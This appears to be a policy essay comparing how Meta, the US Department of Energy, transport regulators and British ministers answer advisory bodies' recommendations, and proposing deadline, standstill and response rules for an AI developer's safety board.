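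The Board grades Meta's response separately, so Meta can earn a good grade for a refusal. When the Board recommended that Meta publish its list of dangerous organisations and individuals, Meta declined, and the Board graded its response comprehensive. Meta and the Board sometimes disagree about what Meta did. The Board recommended that users be able to appeal to a human when an automated system removes their post for nudity. Meta lists this recommendation as fully implemented and complete, but the Board lists it in its tracker as one Meta declined after a feasibility assessment. The tracker has no date, so Meta may have acted on the recommendation after the Board graded it.

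Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 Oversight Board recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025, or about 261. This figure includes recommendations that Meta has only agreed to consider, and any that it later rejects count towards the 80% until then.

The Board's figure is lower and sounds firmer. A blog post, *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), summarises the Board's report of December 2025, according to which Meta had implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. How much that means depends on which of the tracker's grades count as implementation. The first 40 entries in the tracker, all from the Board's early cases, show how far the choice matters:

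| The Board's grade for implementation | Entries |
|---|---|
| Published information demonstrates full implementation | 12 |
| Published information demonstrates partial implementation | 4 |
| Meta reports implementation or existing work, without published proof | 14 |
| Progress reported | 5 |
| Declined, omitted or reframed | 5 |

Counting only full implementation with published proof gives 30%. Adding partial implementation gives 40%, and adding Meta's unproven reports gives 75%. The Board's overall figure is also 75%, probably by coincidence, since these are 40 old entries out of more than 300. But a reader who sees "75 percent implemented" should check which of these categories it includes.

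Even proven implementation may achieve little, so figures that measure results are more useful. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, writes for Meta that the company followed the Board's guidance on telling users when it removes a post after a government complaint. Over one year, the rate at which it sent these notices rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. The blog post also cites the Board's report that Instagram posts containing the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" ("death to Khamenei") increased by 29% after the Board ruled on Iranian protest content. That increase depends on events in Iran as well as on Meta's rules, so the figures on notices are better evidence.

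### Fewer reports, and Meta's money

Meta used to report on its progress every quarter. In its report for the last quarter of 2023, it announced a move to two reports a year, which it says it and the Board decided on together. Meta wanted its staff to spend their limited time carrying out recommendations, to match the reporting schedule to its teams' half-yearly plans, and to publish "fewer repetitive appendix entries".

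These aims are reasonable, and a quarterly report with nothing new in it helps nobody, but reporting every six months delays news of changes. Meta published its report on the second half of 2025 on 19 March 2026, so a change made early in July could have taken more than eight months to appear there. The reports are also still repetitive. The appendix to that report has 89 entries, of which 49 are in progress, and in many of these Meta promises only an update in a later report. Entries repeat because Meta has set no deadline for finishing the work, so reporting once a year would not solve the problem.

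Meta lists 17 recommendations under a fourth status, "Long Term", which its table does not use, and names a quarter for the next update on them. One recommendation concerns when users may write "death to" a political leader. Meta first answered it in March 2023 and has promised the next update for the first quarter of 2027.

The Board also depends on Meta's money. According to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), the Board announced in May 2026 that Meta had committed funds to keep it running through 2028, but did not disclose the amount. In 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years. This dependence gives the Board a reason not to grade Meta too harshly as the next renewal approaches.

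In the Board's defence, its money is held in a trust and covers several years, which makes it harder for Meta to punish a single unwelcome decision. The tracker is also some evidence of independence, since the Board graded ten of those first 40 responses as not comprehensive. The headline figure worries me less because the grades are public, but a high figure makes Meta look responsive and the Board look effective, so the counting should be done by someone who gains from neither.

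### The minimum content of a useful answer

Meta's record suggests five things that a rule should require in every answer.

1. **One decision for each recommendation, in the board's own words.** Meta has split, merged and renumbered some of the Board's early recommendations. It folded a proposal for regular audits of automated removals into a different recommendation, and the Board graded that response not comprehensive. The decision should be to accept, to accept a stated part, to adopt a stated alternative or to reject. A company that needs longer should have to name the question it is investigating and the day on which it will decide.
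2. **A reason that deals with the board's argument.** If the company refuses for lack of feasibility, it should identify the obstacle. If it relies on a fact, such as the rarity of a mistake, it should give the number.
3. **A named action.** "Work related to the guidance" could be almost anything, whereas a reader can check whether a company has added two links.
4. **A date for the action.** A deadline for the answer does nothing to hurry what the answer promises.
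5. **A test of completion.** The board should propose it together with the recommendation. A company that objects to the test should say so in its answer and offer another, and should not be free to close the recommendation later by its own standard.

The invented developer's board wants it to delay a model until the model passes a test on breaking into hospital computers. The company could meet a 60-day deadline by replying that it takes security very seriously and is assessing the feasibility of the proposal, then launch the model the next morning. Under the five requirements, it would have to commit itself. It might reject the delay because half of the test uses software that hospitals no longer run, and offer to limit the model to 300 vetted customers from the day of launch. It might also promise a corrected test within six weeks and agree that the matter stays open until the outside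 examiners have published the result. The board might still think this is a bad decision, but it could check the company's reason by asking a hospital which software it runs.

Requirements of this kind take time to meet, and a company with hundreds of recommendations to answer will be tempted to reuse its paragraphs, as listed companies have done when corporate governance codes made them explain themselves. A board can limit the problem by making fewer, more specific recommendations. It also helps if the board can reject an inadequate answer and ask for another, as some safety investigators do. Meta's Board can mark a response "not comprehensive", but Meta's promise to answer within 60 days does not oblige it to try again.

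## Deadlines, silence and the second round

American nuclear safety law, unlike Meta's promise to answer its Oversight Board within 60 days, provides for a second response if the first is a refusal. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to advise the Secretary of Energy on safety at the sites where the country makes nuclear weapons, takes them apart and stores the waste. The Secretary both runs those sites and regulates their safety, and the Board cannot order the Secretary to do anything. But if the Secretary refuses a recommendation, the Board can make the Secretary reconsider it and give Congress the reasons.

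### From draft to plan

The procedure in the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) has six steps.

1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft, with its findings and data, at least 30 days before it issues the recommendation. The Secretary has 30 days to comment, or longer if the Board agrees.
2. The Board issues the recommendation, publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and gives the public 30 days to comment.
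3. Within 45 days of that publication, the Secretary must accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part, and describe what the department will do. The Board may add up to 45 days. The Secretary publishes the answer, and the public has another 30 days to comment on it.
4. If the Secretary has rejected any part, the Board must either reaffirm the recommendation or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish it with reasons and report it to six committees of Congress.
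5. The Secretary sends the Board a plan for carrying out whatever the final decision accepts, within 90 days of publishing that decision. The Secretary can take 45 more days by explaining the delay to the Board and the committees.
6. The Secretary completes the plan within a year of sending it, or tells the committees why it will take longer and when it will be finished.

Congress added the draft stage in 2013. It adds a month, but it lets the Secretary correct a factual mistake before the Board has defended it in public. The public sends comments to the Board, which must forward them to the Secretary, so an outside engineer can point out a weak reason before the decision is final.

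A Secretary who accepts a recommendation can still cite a lack of money, or a conflict with the number of weapons the country needs that year, but must report this to the President and the committees. Most ways to refuse or delay therefore involve writing to people with power over the department, which is what Bovens calls diagonal accountability.

If the Board decides that a recommendation concerns an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, it skips the draft and sends the recommendation to the Secretary and the President at the same time. The Secretary advises the President, who decides. The Board then publishes the recommendation, and the President tells the committees what he decided and why. Congress set no fixed deadline for the decision. It dealt with urgency mainly by moving the decision up from the Secretary, whose facilities are in question, to the President. A company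 could copy this by sending urgent recommendations to its directors instead of to the team preparing the launch.

### One recommendation, from 2020 to 2026

In August 2018 the Department of Energy proposed changes to its main regulation on nuclear safety. At the time, the contractors who run the sites had to analyse what could go wrong at each facility, and the department had to approve their updated analysis every year. The department wanted to drop this annual approval. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board commented that October, during the public consultation, and got no formal response, according to its later letter (2020).

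On 21 February 2020 the Board instead used its statutory power to issue Recommendation 2020-1, which had 11 parts. Among other things, it wanted the department to keep the annual approvals while investigating why they caused trouble, and to set up a formal process for upgrading ageing equipment. The Department of Energy's *Recommendation 2020-1, Nuclear Safety Requirements* lists the correspondence with dates, which show how long each step took.

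| Step | Limit in the statute | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary's answer | 45 days from publication, plus up to 45 if the Board agrees | 90 days (11 June 2020) |
| Board reaffirms or revises | None | 355 days (1 June 2021) |
| Secretary's final decision | 30 days | 99 days (8 September 2021) |
| Publication of the final decision | None | 72 days (19 November 2021) |
| Implementation plan | 90 days from publication, plus 45 with an explanation | 220 days (27 June 2022) |
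| Completion of the plan | One year, or a report to Congress | Unfinished in July 2026 |

Dan Brouillette, then Secretary of Energy, asked for more time on the 45th day and answered on the 90th. In the Department of Energy's *DOE Response to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2020-1* (2020), he rejected eight parts of the recommendation and accepted three in part. He rejected five because the department was already considering the subject in its current rulemaking, and the other three because the subject was outside that rulemaking. A Secretary could reject any recommendation about the regulation on one of those two grounds.

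The Board complained in September that the department had given no "substantive technical basis" for its rejections, and said that no law stopped it from giving one while a rule was pending. This was a little unfair, because the department had argued at some length against the recommendation on annual approvals, saying that contractors were in effect submitting the same changes twice. But for the three parts it called out of scope, it offered only a promise to study whether the regulation should change later.

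The department published its new regulation on 19 October 2020, without the annual approvals. The Board did not reaffirm its recommendation until the following June. Because the rule was already final, the Board had to rewrite the recommendation around it, and asked for periodic reviews in place of the annual approvals it had wanted to keep (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2021). Congress had given the Board no deadline for reaffirming a recommendation, and the Board took longer to do so than the department took over any of its answers.

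The new Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, had 30 days to make a final decision. On 2 August, a month after that limit, Granholm (2021) wrote that she needed more time because of the revisions, and gave no date. On 8 September she accepted every part of the recommendation, with reservations that she set out in the Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2021). She would analyse whether to amend the regulation again but would not promise to amend it, because in her view rulemaking law did not let her commit to an outcome in advance. She also agreed to an independent review of how the department and its contractors prepared and approved safety documents, but denied that dropping the annual approvals had raised a safety concern. The Board's chair, Connery (2021), replied that some of the responses "do not fully embrace" what the Board had recommended.

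The second round only partly explains the move from refusal to acceptance, because a new administration had taken office between the two answers and the Board had changed what it was asking for. But if the procedure had ended with the first answer, Brouillette's refusals would have stood and Granholm would have had no duty to look at them.

The implementation plan arrived 85 days after the latest date the statute allowed. Connery (2022) judged that the plan could achieve most of what the Board wanted if the department carried it out with the Board's concerns in mind. The department carried out much of it. In its annual report to Congress, the Department of Energy (2026) counts 17 milestones, 11 of which it had completed before October 2024.

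The most important document, a new order to settle the department's ambiguous safety requirements, was still missing. According to Lee (2026), a member of the Board, the department had committed to issuing it by 27 December 2024. In May 2025 the department told the Board that it could not estimate a date for the order or for two revised standards. In July 2026, nearly five years after Granholm accepted the recommendation, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported that the department had still not responded about the missing work.

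By then the Board could not start again. Its *Enabling Legislation* (2016) sets a quorum of three members, and the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* reports that the Board had lacked one since Connery retired at the end of January 2025. GAO, the audit office of Congress, warned that the Board could fall to one member in October 2025 and lose its ability to issue recommendations. The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington state, quoted a warning that after a year without a quorum the Board could offer "only nonbinding advice". The Board's recommendations had never been binding, but it stood to lose the power to make the Secretary answer them. The President appoints the members, so the government that has to answer the Board's recommendations can also leave it with too few members to issue any. A drafter could prevent this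 by letting the remaining members keep issuing recommendations until someone fills the vacancies.

The Board has also used a reporting requirement to follow up on a rejected recommendation. In December 2019 it reaffirmed a recommendation about facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen (Federal Register, 2020). The department rejected it. In October 2023 the Board required an annual report on the department's efforts to protect workers there from a large release of tritium, for example in a fire after an earthquake. This let the Board monitor the hazard without first getting the department to agree on the remedy. The department then missed the April 2026 deadline for the report.

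### Investigators who grade the answers

Accident investigators routinely review whether the responses to their recommendations are adequate. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and makes recommendations to regulators, manufacturers and operators. Under 49 U.S.C. 1135, the Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation addressed to the department within 90 days of receiving it. The Secretary must state whether the department intends to adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable for anything it will adopt and reasons for anything it refuses.

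The NTSB then gives the recommendation a status, which it updates as correspondence continues. "Open, Acceptable Response" means that the addressee's plan is good enough but unfinished. "Open, Unacceptable Response" means that the NTSB disagrees with the response and is still pressing for action, so an addressee cannot close a recommendation by refusing it. When the NTSB closes a recommendation, it records whether the action was acceptable. It has a separate status for an acceptable alternative, which would suit a company that achieves the purpose of a recommendation by other means.

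The NTSB has long put its acceptance rate at between 70% and a little over 80%, depending on the period and the method. This rate should be read as carefully as Meta's 80%. If it covers only closed recommendations, one that an addressee has resisted for ten years doesn't lower the rate until the NTSB gives up and closes it. But at least the investigators assign the grades, not the addressee.

The statutory duty to respond does not extend to private companies, and one of the best-known failures to reply was Tesla's. After a fatal crash in Florida involving Tesla's Autopilot, the NTSB recommended in September 2017 that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for, and find better ways to detect whether the driver was paying attention. The other five replied, but in February 2020 the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, told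 a public meeting that Tesla had not done so after 881 days. Sumwalt could embarrass Tesla by disclosing the delay, but he had no rule requiring the company to reply.

European law on air accidents closes that gap. Article 18 of Regulation 996/2010 applies to any addressee of a safety recommendation, including an aircraft maker or an airline. The addressee must report within 90 days of receiving the recommendation what it has done or is considering, how long the work will take, and why, if it is taking no action. The investigating authority then has 60 days from receiving the reply to tell the addressee whether it considers the reply adequate, and it must give reasons if it disagrees with a decision to take no action.

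The European regulation sets a deadline for investigators to respond to an addressee's reply. This improves on the American nuclear statute, which sets no deadline for the Board's rejoinder, so the Board could spend 355 days preparing it. But the nuclear statute requires a second decision, whereas Article 18 of the European regulation does not require an addressee whose reply is inadequate to send a better one. A rule for AI companies could include both the deadline and the second decision, for example by giving the advisory board 30 days to find an answer inadequate and the company another 30 to reply.

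### What a deadline has to settle

A deadline in days means little unless the rule fixes when the count starts. The Secretary of Energy's 45 days to respond to Recommendation 2020-1 ran from its publication, three weeks after the Board sent it. The Board published it, so the department could not gain time by delaying publication. But the 90 days for the implementation plan ran from the publication of the Secretary's final decision, which the department took 72 days to publish.

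A company could gain time in the same way if it had the right to check a recommendation for trade secrets before publication and the deadline started only then. It is safer to start the deadline on the day the board sends the recommendation and let any dispute over redactions continue in the meantime.

In the case of Recommendation 2020-1, the Board controlled the extension for the first answer, and Brouillette kept to it exactly. The statute allows no extension for the final decision, but Granholm took one. For the plan, she was entitled to 45 more days if she explained why. She announced that she was taking them, then overran those too. This single case suggests that a deadline the addressee must ask someone else to extend may be more effective than a strict deadline with no remedy for missing it.

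Granholm had a fair reason for wanting more time, because the Board had changed its recommendation and her staff had to analyse the new version. A rule could restart the full response period when a board revises a recommendation and allow only a short period when it repeats one. Without such a rule, a company would have to answer a new proposal in the time meant for an old one, or a board could keep a company answering by making small changes.

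Rules about silence are the hardest to draft. Under the nuclear statute, the second round begins if the Secretary, in a response, rejects any part of a recommendation. Under that wording, a Secretary who never responds doesn't trigger the second round, and so avoids both the reaffirmation and the report to Congress that a rejection would bring. The drafter could have prevented this by treating silence after the deadline as a rejection.

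The Board had the same difficulty with its requests for information. By law it must report to Congress every six months on the written requests the Secretary has denied, but an official who doesn't reply hasn't denied anything. In January 2026 Lee wrote that the Secretary had not formally denied any request, and listed the delays as concerns. In her July report she listed eight explicit denials and separately classed the long-overdue items as "constructively denied". That reading was sensible, but it was the Board's own, and the department could dispute it. The NTSB had decided in advance how to treat silence, with a status for recommendations it closes as unacceptable because no response came.

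Silence could instead count as acceptance. This would produce answers, though many would be one-line refusals sent on the last day. It could also commit a company to a technical change that none of its engineers had studied, which can be dangerous in a safety system. Treating silence as a refusal without reasons seems better, because it opens the next stage and doesn't imply that the company has agreed to anything.

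### When the launch comes before the answer

Suppose the invented developer's advisory board adopts its recommendation on 1 March 2027, and the company plans to launch on 22 March. With 60 days to respond, the company could wait until 30 April to answer, more than five weeks after the launch. The 56 days that English coroners allow would end on 26 April. A two-week deadline, like the one in the EU's rules on its AI scientific panel, would fall on 15 March, a week before the launch. If the company publishes the model's weights at launch, the numbers from which anyone can run a copy, an answer in April would come too late to recall them.

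Real models have followed one another about this quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. If an advisory board had made a recommendation about GPT-5.1 on the day it came out, a 60-day deadline would have given OpenAI until 11 January 2026 to answer, a month after it released GPT-5.2.

The simplest remedy is a shorter deadline, but some answers need time. The developer's staff might have to repeat the hospital test, ask the outside examiners how they scored it and work out what a delay would cost. With only two weeks, they would be tempted to reply that the company is assessing the proposal. But more time does not guarantee better reasons. Brouillette used all of his 90 days and still rejected three parts of Recommendation 2020-1 as out of scope.

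One way around this is to give the company seven days to say whether it will launch on the planned date, and why, and 60 days to answer everything else. The directors presumably know within a week whether they intend to launch, even if they don't yet know how to fix the test.

Even a short response deadline fails if the launch is only five days away. A standstill avoids this problem by forbidding the action until a certain date or event. The EU uses one for national product rules. Under Directive 2015/1535, a member state that drafts a technical regulation must notify the European Commission and wait three months before adopting it. If the Commission or another member state issues a detailed opinion that the draft would obstruct trade, the wait usually grows to six months, and the state must report what it proposes to do about the objection. It may still adopt the rule after the wait. The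 Court of Justice has held that national courts must not apply a regulation adopted during the standstill, so a government gains little by ignoring the waiting period.

The nuclear Board has no standstill, so the department may act while a recommendation is pending, as it did with the regulation in October 2020. In 2025 the Board's staff had concerns about fire protection at an underground laboratory in Nevada. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that runs the weapons sites, was considering an exemption from its safety requirements there. The staff spent five months trying to discuss this with the agency, and in that time the agency's leaders conditionally approved the exemption, although its own experts had concluded that it was not technically justifiable, as Lee reported. Even a formal recommendation would not have required the agency to wait.

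If a standstill made the developer wait until the 60-day deadline, the developer would lose 39 days of sales. The delay could also prolong a risk if the new model is safer than the one customers are using. A board that wanted to stop a product could time its recommendations for the week before each launch.

Most of this burden would disappear if the standstill ended when the company answered. The developer would then have three weeks to write its reasons, and if it published them by 21 March, it could launch on time even if it refused the recommendation. The board could use such a rule only if it knew that a launch was coming, so the company would also have to give it notice, perhaps 30 days ahead. Boards do not always get this kind of information. In 2026, the documents that the department refused to give the nuclear Board included the schedule of planned experiments in Nevada, which the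 Board wanted in order to plan its oversight.

A company could abuse this arrangement by publishing an empty answer and launching the same afternoon. To prevent this, someone outside the company could have three working days to check that the answer addresses each recommendation and gives a reason, without judging whether the reason is right. The check has to stay that narrow because if the board could extend the standstill until it was satisfied, it would have a veto and its advice would become binding. The company should also be free to release an urgent security fix at once and answer within a few days, because attackers could exploit the flaw while users wait.

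## How law binds governments to answer

Few governments answer advisers under rules as elaborate as those for America's nuclear weapons sites. Most such duties are a sentence or two long, and a few words determine how much freedom the government keeps. British ministers only "aim" to answer a parliamentary committee on time, while a Welsh public body needs a good reason to depart from some of a commissioner's recommendations. Several statutes fall between these two and require ministers to explain themselves, some by a fixed date.

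### The two-month custom at Westminster

Select committees are groups of MPs or peers who examine a department or a subject. No statute obliges ministers to answer their reports, including those on AI. But the government "are expected to reply" to a committee's recommendations within two months of publication, according to the UK Parliament procedural note *Government response to the decision made by the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee*.

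Ministers describe the custom more gently. In January 2015 Lord Lexden, a Conservative peer, asked whether the government planned to answer House of Lords committees better and faster. The minister replied that departments "aim to provide considered responses" within two months, and offered to help with individual cases, according to the exchange reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Select Committee Reports* (2015). The two-month limit comes from the Osmotherly rules, the government's guidance to its own civil servants, then set out in the Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014). Because the government writes this guidance, it can change the limit.

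A committee can do little about a late reply except publicize it. In February 2025 the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee chased the Cabinet Office, the department that issues the guidance, for outstanding answers in its *Letter to Rt Hon Pat McFadden MP* (2025). The committee published the letter two weeks later.

A late answer does most harm when a decision is close. On 4 March 2026 the Environmental Audit Committee published a report on Britain's next carbon budget, a legal cap on the country's emissions over five years. UK Parliament's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2025) lists the report with the inquiry's other papers. The committee published the government's answer on 11 June, 99 days later, as its *1st Special Report* (2026), though it may have received the answer earlier. Ministers had to set the budget by the end of June, so anyone who wanted to use their answer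 to argue about the cap had less than three weeks.

The custom can still produce orderly replies. In the UK Government's *Treasury Minutes*, ministers answer each numbered recommendation from the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending. New Zealand is stricter about time, and according to its Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, an answer to a committee's recommendations after an inquiry "must be presented within 60 working days". A cabinet committee must approve the answer first, so the responsible minister cannot simply leave it to officials.

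### A year for the President

American presidents have had a statutory duty to respond to some of their advisers since 1972. Section 6(b) of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 92–463, Approved October 6, 1972 (86 Stat. 770)* (1972), requires the President to tell Congress "either his proposals for action or his reasons for inaction" within one year after a presidential advisory committee submits a public report. Congress has since renumbered the section, but the current text from GovInfo gives the President the same choice.

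The wording rules out a bare "no", which the Irish heritage statute would allow. The President owes the explanation to Congress, not to the committee that gave the advice. This seems to have been deliberate, since a summary of the bill in the legislative history on the General Services Administration (GSA) website describes a duty to report the President's views to Congress.

The Act also lets the President delegate the job. In 1977, Jimmy Carter's Executive Order 12024 gave the President's functions under the Act to the head of the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. Carter kept only the duty to send an annual report on advisory committees. On paper, then, experts could address the President about a subject and get their answer from an official with no authority over it.

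A year is also too long to wait for an answer to advice on something like a newly released AI model. And because the year starts only with a public report, a committee that advises the President in private has no right to an answer.

### The Law Commission's yearly list

The Law Commission recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, often on subjects such as trusts and insurance contracts. Ministers used to neglect its reports, partly because nobody in government had to account for them. The *Law Commission Act 2009* is meant to fix this by requiring the Lord Chancellor, the justice minister, to report to Parliament every year on which of the Commission's proposals the government has carried out and which it has not.

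The amended *Law Commissions Act 1965* (vLex, 1965) requires the Lord Chancellor to report the government's plans for outstanding proposals and "any decision not to implement any of those proposals", with reasons for each such decision. Once the Lord Chancellor has reported a refusal, later reports need not mention that proposal.

Under the duty to report each year on Law Commission proposals, a minister who refuses a proposal has to defend the refusal once, while a minister who never decides only has to describe some plans each year. The first of these reports, the UK Government's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission proposals*, has two pages on proposals the government had carried out and six on those it had not yet carried out, followed by a section on decisions not to implement. A long middle section may reflect a crowded parliamentary timetable more than reluctance, but readers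 have to work out which from the text.

The Act's second part deals with delay less formally. According to the Ministry of Justice's notes on the Act, the Lord Chancellor and the Commission may also agree a written protocol on how they will work together. Under the protocol they agreed in 2010, the responsible minister should give an interim answer within six months of a report and a full one within a year, unless the Commission agrees otherwise. Before the Commission starts a project, the department should also confirm that it seriously intends to reform that area of law. This confirmation is probably more useful than the deadlines, because a department that has asked for advice has some reason to read it, and the Commission avoids spending two years on a report that no department wants.

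Besides the yearly report, there was a special House of Lords procedure for the Law Commission's bills. In January 2013 the Lord Chancellor, Chris Grayling, wrote in his foreword to the UK Government's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission proposals* (2013) that the procedure was working well for uncontroversial changes. One insurance bill had become law and a bill on trusts had just finished its passage. If a shortage of parliamentary time was holding these reforms up, a quicker procedure helped them more than a duty to give reasons for refusing them.

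### The Climate Change Committee's dated answer

The Climate Change Committee, an expert body that advises on emissions targets, has a firmer right to a reply. Under section 37 of the Climate Change Act 2008 (*Part 2 The Committee on Climate Change*), the Secretary of State "must lay before Parliament a response to the points raised" by the committee's yearly progress report. The response is due by 15 October of the same year.

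A minister cannot satisfy this duty with silence or a private letter. But the section does not mention reasons, and a minister can respond to a point without deciding on it. In 2019 the government answered on the day of the 15 October deadline, and the Committee's chief executive, Chris Stark, complained that it had "a plan for a plan", according to the Committee on Climate Change's *Committee comments on Government response to CCC's 2019 Progress Report* (2019).

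The date is also less firm than it looks. The next subsection lets the Secretary of State, the person who has to meet the deadline, extend it by order. The order stands unless one of the Houses of Parliament votes to annul it. Ministers made such orders four years running:

- **2022:** The first of the four is UK Parliament's *Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period) Order* (2022). The Committee had reported in June, and ministers published their answer, UK Government's *Responding to the Climate Change Committee’s (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 recommendations* (2023), on 30 March 2023, more than five months after the original date.
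- **2023:** Ministers moved the deadline to 31 October. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report* (2023), they explained that the Committee had made 300 recommendations, and that Parliament would be away for the party conferences from 19 September to 16 October. They answered on 26 October.
- **2024:** A new government had taken office in July. It moved the deadline to 19 December, according to NQA's *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2024).
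- **2025:** Ministers made the order in early September and answered on 29 October.

The excuse from 2023 is fair, but the conferences are held every autumn, so 15 October was an awkward date to put in a statute. Northern Ireland avoids the problem because its *Section 47* gives the department six months from the day it receives the same Committee's report.

Parliament's power to annul an extension is a weak check. According to the UK Parliament record of the 2025 order, the joint committee that examines such orders for legal defects drew it to both Houses' attention in late October, about a week after the original deadline. The procedure in the two Houses finished in early November, after the government had published its answer, so members who objected to the delay could hardly have shortened it. Under the American nuclear statute, the advisory board decides on the first extension instead.

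Extending a deadline by order at least leaves a public record, and in 2023 it also came with a reason. But a minister who can lawfully extend a deadline never has to write to explain missing it. England's environment department did write such an explanation after missing two dates for answering the Office for Environmental Protection, a watchdog that monitors how environmental law works. The watchdog published the exchange on its website as *Correspondence with Defra on OEP monitoring report response deadlines*.

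*Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (UK Government, October 2025) puts each recommendation next to the government's reply. This layout makes evasion easier to see but does not prevent it. On the Committee's first priority, making electricity cheaper, the government promised to "set out our plans in due course". It said it intended to bring international flights and shipping formally within the emissions caps "at a convenient opportunity".

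In one reply in the same document, the government declined to act in the order the Committee had asked for, without using a word like "reject". The Committee wanted ministers to publish draft policies for the seventh carbon budget before Parliament settled its level, so that members would know what they were voting for. The government suggested that members could instead use a broader plan it was publishing that day. In June 2026 officials said that a delivery plan for the new budget would follow once Parliament had approved the budget, according to Beament in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK’s climate emissions by 2040*.

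The outcome was better for the Committee's advice on the budget's level. In October the government had promised only to consider the Committee's figure and reply in due course, but in June it adopted a target in line with the advice. The Act required ministers to set the level by the end of that month, so they could not keep considering it. This is a small example, but it suggests that a deadline for making a decision is more effective than a deadline for responding to advice.

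The Committee laid its latest report, *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), on 24 June, so the government's next answer is due on 15 October 2026, unless ministers have moved the date again.

### Explaining a different minimum wage

The Low Pay Commission recommends Britain's minimum wage rates. Its members come from business, trade unions and universities. The National Minimum Wage Act 1998 in effect requires the government to comply or explain, because a Secretary of State who departs from the Commission's recommendations must lay before each House of Parliament a report containing "a statement of the reasons for the decision".

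The Commission's first report, in 1998, recommended £3.60 an hour for adults from the age of 21 and £3.20 for workers aged 18 to 20. The government accepted £3.60 but applied it only from age 22, and set the lower rate at £3.00, because it feared that a higher one would reduce young people's employment. The Commission returned to the treatment of 21-year-olds in later reports, but they did not get the adult rate until October 2010, twelve years after the first recommendation. The government had given a specific reason for its first refusal, so the Commission could test that reason against employment figures, which would have been impossible with a vague reply such as "in due course".

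The wage duty is stronger than section 37 because of what triggers it. It applies to a decision about a number, while the climate duty applies to a report that may contain hundreds of recommendations, many of which need no immediate decision. Ministers can't blur the difference between £3.20 and £3.00, or describe the lower figure as progress towards the higher one.

A government may also have to give reasons when it goes further than the advice. In 2015 the Commission recommended £2.80 an hour for apprentices, and the government chose £3.30. A company could also go further than its advisers recommend, for example by delaying a release for longer than they asked, and an explanation would still be useful to them.

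### Financial authorities that must comply or explain

When financial authorities use comply or explain with each other, officials mostly both give and receive the recommendations. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, for example, can make recommendations to Britain's two main financial regulators on a comply-or-explain basis. In June 2014 the committee recommended that they stop mortgage lenders from making more than 15% of their new loans at 4.5 or more times the borrower's income. Both regulators put the limit into effect.

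That may reflect the committee's membership as well as the strength of the duty. The heads of both regulators sit on the committee, so they help write the recommendations they later receive and can raise objections before the vote. The Law Commission's protocol serves a similar purpose by getting a department's commitment first. An outside board lacks this advantage unless the organisation it advises shows it unfinished plans.

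The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole, can address recommendations to national governments as well as to supervisors. Article 17 of Regulation 1092/2010, as first adopted, obliged the addressees to report what they had done and "provide adequate justification for any inaction". The Board judges whether a justification is adequate. If it finds that an addressee has neither followed the recommendation nor justified its inaction, it informs the addressee and the EU institutions. Its staff grade action on a scale from fully compliant to non-compliant, and explanations for inaction as sufficient or insufficient.

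In February 2022 the Board published a recommendation that Austria replace its voluntary guidance on home loans with binding limits. Austria's financial supervisor introduced limits that August. Austrian authorities were also worried about risky mortgages, so the change can't be credited to the Board alone. But it is easy to check whether a government has made a rule binding, and if Austria had done nothing, it would have had to send an explanation to EU bodies in Brussels and Frankfurt, which central bankers would then have graded.

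### When a government must have a good reason

Under the presumption to follow in section 22 of the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, a Welsh minister must follow a recommendation unless an exception applies, such as a "good reason" not to. Section 37, by contrast, leaves a climate minister free to decide whether to follow a recommendation, but requires a report on the decision.

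The duty covers little of the Future Generations Commissioner's work because it applies only to recommendations made after a formal review under section 20. The first Commissioner, Sophie Howe, took office in 2016 but did not report on her first such review until 2021. It examined how public bodies buy goods and services.

Her best-known intervention fell outside the duty because it was not a formal recommendation. The Welsh Government had long planned a new motorway around Newport, and Howe argued against it at the public inquiry. The inspector recommended building it, but in June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road, citing its cost and giving more weight than the inspector had to the environmental harm. He might have rejected it over cost even without Howe's argument, but he did not need section 22 to reach her conclusion.

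A presumption matters more when the addressee would prefer to refuse, and its effect then depends largely on who decides whether a reason is good. Under the Welsh wording, the public body decides, and a court would probably ask only whether the body could rationally have been satisfied. If the wording were "unless there is a good reason", without "is satisfied that", judges would be more likely to decide the question themselves.

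### Should elected ministers have to answer?

All of these duties face a democratic objection. Voters choose a government for its programme and can remove it at the next election, but they cannot remove a commissioner or a panel of experts. Many recommendations also require political judgement as well as expertise. A scientist can estimate the emissions from a new runway, but whether cheaper holidays are worth them is a political question. British ministers once told the Climate Change Committee that "we have to be realistic" and rejected advice that they thought would force families into "costly and burdensome changes to their lifestyles" (Holder, *'We have to be realistic'*).

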